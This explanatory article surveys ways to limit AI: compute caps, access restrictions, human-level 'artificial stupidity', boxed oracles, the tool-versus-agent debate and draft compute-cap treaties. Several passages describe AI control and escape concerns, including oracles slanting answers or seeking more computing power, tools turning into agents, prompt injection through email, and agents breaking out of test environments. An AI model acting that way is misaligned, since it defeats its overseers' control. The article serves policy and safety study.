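# Limits on AI through hardware, software and access, and what they cost in usefulness

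## What can be limited in AI, and what a limit costs

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, agreements and technical measures that restrict how capable an AI system becomes or what it can reach once built. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed them because they fear that people will misuse capable systems, for instance to break into computers, and that a system much more capable than its makers would escape their control. Some limits apply to hardware, such as a cap on the computation used to build one system. Others apply to research, to the skills a finished system has, or to the files, networks and people it can reach. All of them prevent some of the good a system could have done, and much of the dispute over limits is about how large that loss is and who bears it.

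### Chips, data and algorithms

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text, computer code or commands by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The core of a model is a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Developers need data for the model to learn from, algorithms (the methods by which it learns) and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it).

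Engineers count compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. They measure speed in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where raising the exponent by one means ten times as much. The calculations run on AI chips, which are processors built for this work. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip, with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

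Chips attract regulators because they are physical. Haydn Belfield, one of nineteen experts behind a 2024 report on governing compute, argued in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) that hardware is "visible, quantifiable", whereas datasets and algorithms can in principle be copied endlessly. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and can fill a building the size of several football fields, and a handful of companies dominate its supply chain. Belfield compared training to uranium enrichment, which is also long and expensive and uses an input that inspectors can track. The experts conceded that a chip registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", and that restrictions could hamper beneficial AI as well as dangerous AI.

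### Training and inference

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights using large amounts of data, and a training run is one complete instance of this process. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Running the trained model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference. Developers also spend compute on research, testing ideas on experimental models before they commit to a large run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) sorts a developer's compute into research, training and inference.

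A simple rule gives the compute of a pretraining run. Models read text in tokens, fragments of about a word or less. For each token the computer first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then works out how to correct every parameter, which takes about four more. Hence:

**training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

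Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has roughly these dimensions. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter more, which shows how rough such estimates are. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should then count only those. The compute used for reinforcement learning must also be added.

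How long a run takes depends on the hardware:

**training time (seconds) = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly to waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilisation, the example run would take 500 years on a single H100, half a year on 1,000 and about 18 days on 10,000.

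Under this formula, a developer with a tenth of the hardware can still complete the same run by waiting ten times as long, so a moderate shortage of chips delays a model without ruling it out. Developers have already traded time for chips and chips for time. According to Epoch AI, longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and a developer who cannot lengthen runs any further could instead add chips or spread the work over several sites. A cap on total FLOP would block both substitutions, but someone would have to verify how many chips were running and for how long.

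Each use of a model takes far less compute than training it. Inference needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run used as much compute as 45 billion such answers. A handful of chips can run a copy of an existing model, so a limit on training does little to restrict its use. But the same chips can do both training and inference, so a hardware shortage affects the people who use models as well as the companies that train them.

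### Effective compute

As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since a reference date. If new methods let a developer match an older model with a quarter of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with those methods counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

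In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov applied the idea to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. If that model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods found since then give a threefold gain, a developer could now reach the same level with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but the same reasoning applies to any cap on raw compute. A fixed cap allows stronger models every year, and the faster methods improve, the sooner developers can build the models it was meant to prevent.

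Figures from Anthropic suggest that this is already a practical problem. On 4 December 2026 the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). backslashN noted that the total includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders had assumed, since much of the recent gain came from algorithms. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that progress could speed up even without larger runs as AI takes over more of the algorithm research. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, and outsiders cannot check the figure. Still, the disclosure also weakens the case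 for legal thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models.

If compute is becoming a less reliable measure, a regulator might use one closer to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the pretraining stage (lower is better). Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but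 scored 137 against o3's 149. Radar Digital, which relayed these scores, cautioned that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the test settings varied. The difference in data doesn't affect the comparison among the three Claude models, which is enough to support Kaplan's objection. A limit on pretraining alone would also reward developers for shifting effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

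### Four places where a limit can bite

**Chips and compute.** A government can restrict who buys AI chips, how many a data centre may hold, or how much calculation one training run may use. These limits can also block the chips' other uses, which are substantial. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A blanket limit on chips would therefore fall in large part on users who don't train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. The Cambridge experts wanted to exempt small-scale and non-AI computing for this reason, which spares many users but requires someone to enforce the boundary.

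A law or treaty can limit AI methods by forbidding certain kinds of research, or a company can withhold what it discovers. The methods that make a model stronger often also make it cheaper, so the public would give up lower prices and energy use along with more capable systems. These limits are harder to enforce than limits on hardware, because ideas can't be spotted in satellite images the way data centres can.

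Developers can limit a model's skills by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by training the finished model to refuse certain requests. Knowing how to break into a computer also helps people secure it, so a model without that knowledge is less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

**Access** limits restrict who may use a model and what the model itself may use, such as the internet, a company's files, a payment system or the controls of a machine. Excluded customers get no use from the model, and the remaining customers cannot use it for any task that requires a permission the model lacks.

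The loss of usefulness is easier to see with limits on access than with other limits. Users soon notice when a capable assistant lacks a permission. The loss from a compute cap can only be estimated, because nobody can identify the medicine or software that a larger training run would have produced.

An AI assistant might be able to draft an email but not read the inbox or send the reply. The user then has to find the message, paste it in, explain what was agreed last week, copy the draft back and send it. Drafting is perhaps a third of the work. If the assistant can read the inbox, it can find last week's agreement itself, but it can also see bank letters and password resets. Permission to send lets it answer the morning's email unattended, and also makes it possible for it to send a confidential attachment to the wrong client. It may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted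 in an incoming message, which is known as prompt injection. The user could approve every reply before it is sent, which would prevent some of these mistakes but use up some of the time saved.

The same permission that makes an AI assistant useful also allows it to do harm. With access to an inbox, a more capable assistant can do both more good and more damage than a weak one. This is the central tension in limiting AI. It is strongest for agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, because they can do very little without access.

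### The largest training runs and the strongest models in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier.

Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, but probably no longer the largest overall. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cited a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

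| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | New York Times, in Parekh |

Developers mostly keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so a single disclosure could change the ranking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that its Claude Mythos also took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so it is compatible with his guess.

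The largest data centres can now easily handle runs of this size. Epoch AI rated the one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle as equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a site would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks. By November 2026, the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. Epoch AI's staff gave those two and four other models real tasks from their own work, and none of the six met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

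## Early proposals to limit a single machine

Researchers proposed limits on individual machines long before the treaty drafts and bills of 2025 and 2026. Most of them had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work a person can, and worried that it would soon become far more capable than its makers. Some wanted to limit such a machine to human speed and memory. Others wanted to leave its abilities alone but cut it off from the world, so that it could only answer questions.

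### Slowing a machine to human level

Programmers have often made software worse on purpose. In Turing test contests, where judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, some chatbots make deliberate typing errors. Designers of shooting games make computer opponents miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack before taking damage. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed doing something similar for safety, to make an AGI no more capable than an average person. They used the term "artificial stupidity" for limits that designers deliberately introduce to reduce a machine's ability at a task to a human's level.

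Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal required figures for what a person can do. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 connections each. At one bit per connection, it could store at most about 10¹⁵ bits, though neuroscientists don't know exactly how the connections encode information. Working memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two. People need up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. By Hick's law, each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds the same amount of time to a choice. For overall speed, the proposal used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second.

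The table compares these figures with the proposed limits for a machine. The last column gives rough values for Llama 3-70B, the 2024 model from the earlier calculations, at 16 bits per parameter and 50 tokens per second.

| Resource | Human limit | Proposed machine limit | Llama 3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | at most 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁷ bits; more than 10 gigabytes is unsafe | about 10¹² bits |
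| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | two or three pointers to stored items | about 8,000 tokens |
| Reaction time | up to 0.1 seconds for a complex image | a similar artificial delay | no deliberate delay |
| Operations per second | at most 10¹⁷ | below the human rate, with no fixed figure | about 7 × 10¹² |

The storage figure of 10⁷ bits comes from Alan Turing, who guessed in 1950 that a machine of that size might pass his test. It is a little over one megabyte, or the plain text of two novels. The ceiling of 10 gigabytes is meant to keep the machine from storing a copy of Wikipedia, which would give it a large part of human knowledge. By the paper's figure, English Wikipedia took up 12 gigabytes compressed. Hard drives are too cheap for their price to keep a machine under either limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that enough drives to match the brain's storage capacity would cost $50,000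 or less, but they seem to have confused bits with bytes, so the true figure at 2017 prices was nearer $6,000.

The early proposals did not set a clock speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion cycles, but the brain does far more in parallel, so a processor slowed to the brain's rate might never show human-level intelligence in real time. The proposals also treated a simple count of operations as an unreliable limit. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and did not necessarily find efficient methods, so a better-designed program could outperform a person with fewer operations.

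The paper also proposes limits in software, to keep the machine from being slow but brilliant. Designers would forbid it to rewrite its own code, or encrypt the code to make that harder. Operators would have logs, which the machine could not erase, of how much computing each task used. Designers would also build in human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating what a plan requires, would spoil any plan to seize power. Functional fixedness would make the machine use objects only for their customary purposes. But the same biases would spoil a construction schedule or an inventive repair, and the paper offers no way to confine them to dangerous plans. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter journal version, leaves the biases out.

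Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves pointed out the weakest point of their proposal, writing that "a limited initial hardware is not a real restriction" if the machine can buy more computing online. Their hardware limits therefore depend on blocking its access to payment systems and cloud providers, or on making it obey a rule against using them. They conceded that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult and might conflict with corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by its operators. They also doubted whether a machine under such heavy constraints could be generally intelligent, and said that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design.

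### Human limits and present-day models

The scheme suits present models badly, because a speed limit at the upper estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁷ operations per second, would hardly affect the use of a model like Llama 3-70B. A machine running at that limit has the peak speed of about 100 H100 chips. At two operations per parameter for each token, it could in principle produce some 700,000 tokens per second with this model. At 40% utilisation, it could train the model from scratch in five years.

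A lower estimate of the brain's computing speed gives a very different result. The 2018 paper gives the roboticist Hans Moravec's figure as 100 million instructions per second. At that speed, Llama 3-70B would need more than 20 minutes for each token. In the journal version, Trazzi and Yampolskiy give a figure a million times higher, which would allow about 700 tokens per second. The earlier number is almost certainly a misprint. The corrected figure is still a thousandth of Bostrom's upper bound, and a regulator would have to choose a limit between the two.

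The memory limits are too strict. Llama 3-70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is 14 times the 10-gigabyte ceiling and more than 100,000 times Turing's figure. With only three items in working memory, a model would have to reread a contract clause by clause, as people do, and would lose much of its advantage over them. A smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, just fits under the storage ceiling. Models of that size become more capable as methods improve, so the ceiling would restrict AI less over time, as would a fixed cap on training compute.

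A more basic problem is that an AI can be above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy had in mind cases such as the board game Go, where programs went from strong amateur to superhuman within months. Language models have developed far less evenly. They can recall facts from more fields than any person and write a page in seconds, yet even the leading ones fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trial. A general slowdown would reduce all of a model's abilities, so by the time its recall had fallen to that of an average person, it might be useless for the jobs it already does poorly.

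Designers could instead reduce each ability separately, but they would need to know the human limit for every task. Trazzi and Yampolskiy called on data scientists to collect these measurements, which had not been gathered in one place. As the earlier paper shows, a designer who wanted to specify human limits completely would have to know which questions a person could answer in a given time and what answers people tend to give. A machine with that knowledge could already pass the Turing test.

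If the scheme worked, its owner would have a worker of average ability that could be copied. Such a worker would still be useful, but the ability to copy it leaves a gap in the safety case, because a thousand capped machines could divide up a project that one of them could never finish. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's notion of collective superintelligence, in which a large number of lesser minds together far outperform any existing system, but they propose no limit on the number of machines.

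### A machine that only answers questions

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways to control one. Yampolskiy published a paper the same year on confinement, which means running an AI on an isolated computer with tightly restricted inputs and outputs. The operators of an isolated oracle type in a question, read the answer and decide for themselves what to do.

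Isolation reduces an oracle's usefulness less than it would reduce that of most other systems, because an oracle only needs to receive questions and return answers. A mathematician who wants a proof can put the whole problem into the question, and the oracle needs no inbox, bank account or live connection to solve it. An isolated email assistant would lose most of its value. Still, an isolated oracle has no information about events after its training unless someone types it in, it can't run experiments to resolve uncertainty, and people have to carry out everything it recommends.

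Operators can restrict the answers further, which gives the oracle less room to mislead than free text does but makes it far less useful. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that an oracle limited to yes-or-no questions could reply with a single bit. Each such reply can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so picking out one promising compound from a million takes about 20 questions, and the replies don't explain why the compound should work.

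People can rely on an isolated oracle most safely when its answers are easier to check than to find. If it proposes two factors of a large number, one multiplication shows whether they are correct, but testing an economic policy it proposes could take years and do harm in the meantime. Many of the questions people would most want a superhuman adviser to answer are as hard to check as the economic policy.

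The people who developed the idea did not think isolation was enough. Armstrong and his co-authors found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach, and Bostrom recommended isolation only as a supplement to giving the system goals compatible with human survival. Isolation falls short mainly because the machine's answers still leave the box. An oracle with bad goals could slant its answers to serve them, and operators who could verify every answer would have little need for an oracle. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. This would catch errors peculiar to one machine but not errors they all shared, and it would withhold a correct answer whenever even one machine got it wrong.

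Good goals are also hard to specify for an oracle. A system that aims to answer correctly does better if people ask it easy questions, or if the world becomes simpler to predict. Its understanding of what counts as "staying in the box" may shift as it learns more. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that an oracle would have an incentive to acquire more computing power and to control which questions people ask it. Russell still preferred an oracle to a general-purpose agent. He wrote that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers.

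Bostrom also worried that an oracle that worked as intended would give its owners enormous power. Isolating the machine would not restrict what they did with its answers, or stop them from connecting it to the outside world to make it more useful.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012) objected to picturing an oracle as a dangerous agent in a box. He was explaining on the forum LessWrong why the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he was then co-executive director, did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AGI. He thought the institute had neglected a simpler possibility, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who is free to ignore it.

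Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely results and other actions that scored well, while the agent carries out A. He argued that because the tool is not instructed to bring about a high value of P, it has no motive to deceive anyone and does not need to be confined. Programmers who can separate the two steps can leave out the instruction to act. Practically all existing software worked as a tool or could do so, and he thought this should be the default picture of an AGI too.

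Some readers told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Once people had seen that a review step worked as intended, they could let the system skip it. This procedure is sensible, but it gradually turns a tool into an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He classed Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", the category from which Karnofsky had tried to separate them. Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, questioned whether planning and acting would stay separate. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, the plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it is one of those resources and perhaps the most effective. The person could still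 refuse, but would then be rejecting the plan that the tool had scored highest.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, set out the fullest reply, which rests on economics and on learning. The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person has to review each result, then however fast the machine becomes:

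**greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the original time**

Suppose a task takes an hour, half of it machine time and half human review. A machine 100 times faster cuts the hour to just over 30 minutes, 99% of which is review. Without the review, the task would take 18 seconds. Removing the reviewer therefore saves a larger share of the time as the machine improves, and at some point an owner may accept a system that is worse in other respects to get that saving.

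Reviewers can also stop improving the work they review. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected among moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the rules are fixed and the result is never in dispute. An employer has no equally clear way to tell whether a report is good, so a reviewer may remain useful there for longer.

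The argument from learning is that agents become more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to consult will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records did not contain. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can do everything the tool does and can choose not to act when acting would not help.

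If an agent can do everything a tool can do and more, its best option is at least as good as the tool's best, assuming the agent has learned when to hold back. By the same reasoning, its worst option is at least as bad as the tool's worst. The proof therefore gives users a reason to want agents and an equally general reason to be wary of them.

### How the prediction has fared

In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the technical reasons. With reinforcement learning, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also expected a tool to show its reasoning, but modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its result. He saw a greater risk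 that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not abandon it.

Gwern was right about the economics. Users connected GPT-3 to command lines soon after OpenAI opened access to it in 2020. By 2026 the leading developers were selling agents that run code, browse the web and send messages, and some of these agents had broken out of their test environments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, explains the shift much as Gwern had predicted it, saying that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. Yudkowsky has argued against the tool idea since 2012 and is not neutral, but the developers' products support this claim.

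The evidence on learning is more mixed. GPT-3 learned by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions, as Karnofsky's tools were supposed to. Yet it could imitate people who make plans and pursue goals, and Gwern wrote that this made the danger of planning inside a tool seem less theoretical. Practice has contributed a good deal to more recent gains, as Kaplan's comparison of three Claude models indicates.

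A developer can, however, train a model by having it act on thousands of practice tasks inside a closed environment, then offer it to the public as a system that only answers questions. Karnofsky's separation therefore survives in part, since a company can still decide whether to connect a model's output to anything. Many people use chat assistants only to answer questions. K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), expected narrow tools to win out economically despite the advantages of agents, and route planners and translation programs continue to do well without much freedom to act. But developers have put a great deal of effort into giving general-purpose models more to do.

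Karnofsky's 2012 post also addressed an argument some people had made to him, that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before other teams did. He wrote that, even if this was right, anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures would have to restrain developers as well as machines. He later joined Anthropic, which sells agents, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he says that many of those in the race do not want to slow down.

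## A draft treaty to cap the size of training runs

A developer that slows its own systems loses ground to rivals that do not, so several authors have proposed a treaty to cap the compute of training runs in every country. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

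The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit compute because inspectors can measure it.

### What the draft allows and forbids

The draft lets anyone do a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without permission. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens of text. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must open their code and data to inspectors and use only methods from an approved list. They also need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom can refuse. (The commentary on this article describes reporting without approval, but the article itself requires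 approval.) Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training, apart from exemptions that the coalition's technical body may grant for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Reinforcement learning counts as training, so developers could not escape the limits by shifting effort to it from pretraining.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need six times as much compute as the cap allows, GPT-4 about 20 times and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues set the cap somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when they wrote. They wanted a margin because methods keep improving and nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

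By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and published the weights of many of them, which no treaty could recall. The draft lets people keep running these models but limits each further training run to 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this allows about 240 billion tokens of new text, which is plenty to update its knowledge but far too little to rebuild it.

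The draft also limits hardware. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may hold a group of AI chips with a combined speed above that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate places count as one group if they work on a task together or share a link faster than 25 gigabits per second. Very few individuals own that much hardware, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

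### Registers, inspections and force

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger group of chips, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register its location, type and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

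Large sites are easy to find because their power lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, and authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews, sting operations and informers. One appendix puts the registration of 16-chip clusters in the second year, which seems inconsistent with the 120 days in the treaty text. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

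Inspectors would then check what the registered chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve users but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

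The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. This is practical because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

When someone reports a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if every member of the Executive Council consents to the inspection. At first, the only members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI development, so each could veto inspections on its own soil. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the data that the technical body collects and by protecting their right to spy on each other's facilities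 with satellites and other remote means.

If a country stays out of the treaty or cheats, members would first impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, the draft permits cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. It forbids using such an attack to take territory or change a government, and other members agree not to retaliate. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

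### How strict is a limit of 16 chips?

The formula for training time shows what a developer could do below the hardware limit. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The table shows how long this cluster and three larger ones would take. The last column gives the times for a run the size of Grok 4's.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (oversight begins) | 10²³ FLOP (cap on retraining an existing model) | 10²⁴ FLOP (cap on new models) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
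|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 5 months | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 64 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months |

For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues give about half these times (7.3 days and two years) because they assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

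As the last column shows, training a model as large as Grok 4 would take nearly two thousand years under the limit. That seems stricter than necessary if models of this size have not caused a catastrophe. If governments wanted such a run to take 50 years, even with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2025, they could permit about 64 chips. That would exempt many small companies and university groups from inspection and leave the authorities with fewer sites to find.

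The objection is sound for a developer who trains a frontier model from scratch with roughly today's methods, but it is weaker for other uses of a hidden cluster. With 64 chips, a developer could break the draft's cap on new models within a year, or within six months using 8-bit numbers. A developer could also start from a powerful open-weight model, in which case 64 chips would reach the limit on further training in five weeks and 16 chips would reach it in five months.

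Better training methods would also quickly use up the tenfold allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a tenfold gain would take just over two years. After eight years at that rate, 16 chips could match a 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, because without that ban a threshold of 16 or 64 chips would not stay safe for long.

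Most of the disagreement is about the cap on training. Someone who would allow new models at the scale of Grok 4 has little reason to inspect clusters of 16 chips. If training is capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, the 16-chip limit leaves much less margin, and Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight.

### An earlier treaty and a cap on speed

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before the institute's draft, together with regulation of all systems above 10²¹ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, described 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. The 10²¹ FLOP threshold is very low, since a single H100 at 50% utilisation would reach it in 23 days.

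Unlike the later draft, the 2023 treaty bans the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, so it would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which had been on sale since March. It also bans human-level AI however little compute the system takes. Its enforcement provisions are much thinner. Countries would report their own large stocks of chips, promise to negotiate an inspection agency later, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with shorter numbers, so they could dispute whether a run counted at all.

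Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a training cap a thousand times higher. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre would begin with an American pause on runs above the cap, add permission systems built into the chips, and then negotiate an international agency with China and other chip-making countries. Dangerous systems below the cap would face stricter legal liability and licensing.

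Under the draft treaty, a model's training total includes the training of any larger model that produced data for it or whose answers it was trained to imitate. Without this rule, a developer could train a small model on the output of a huge one and declare only the small run.

The speed limit addresses a gap in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's scheme, which would have slowed each machine but allowed any number of copies. Under Aguirre's rule, a thousand copies working together would count as one system. The limit is still generous, at the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, or a thousand human brains by Bostrom's upper estimate. Aguirre's accounting rules leave open a large question, which is whether separate users' conversations count as one system. The rules trace each output back to the computations that could have affected it, so two strangers' conversations would be separate. But they also approximate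 a system's speed by the speed of the whole cluster it runs on. By that measure, a public chat service in a data centre as large as New Carlisle, with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, could break the limit just by having many customers.

| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins | Existing models above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Owners must stop using them |
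| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None existed in March 2025 |
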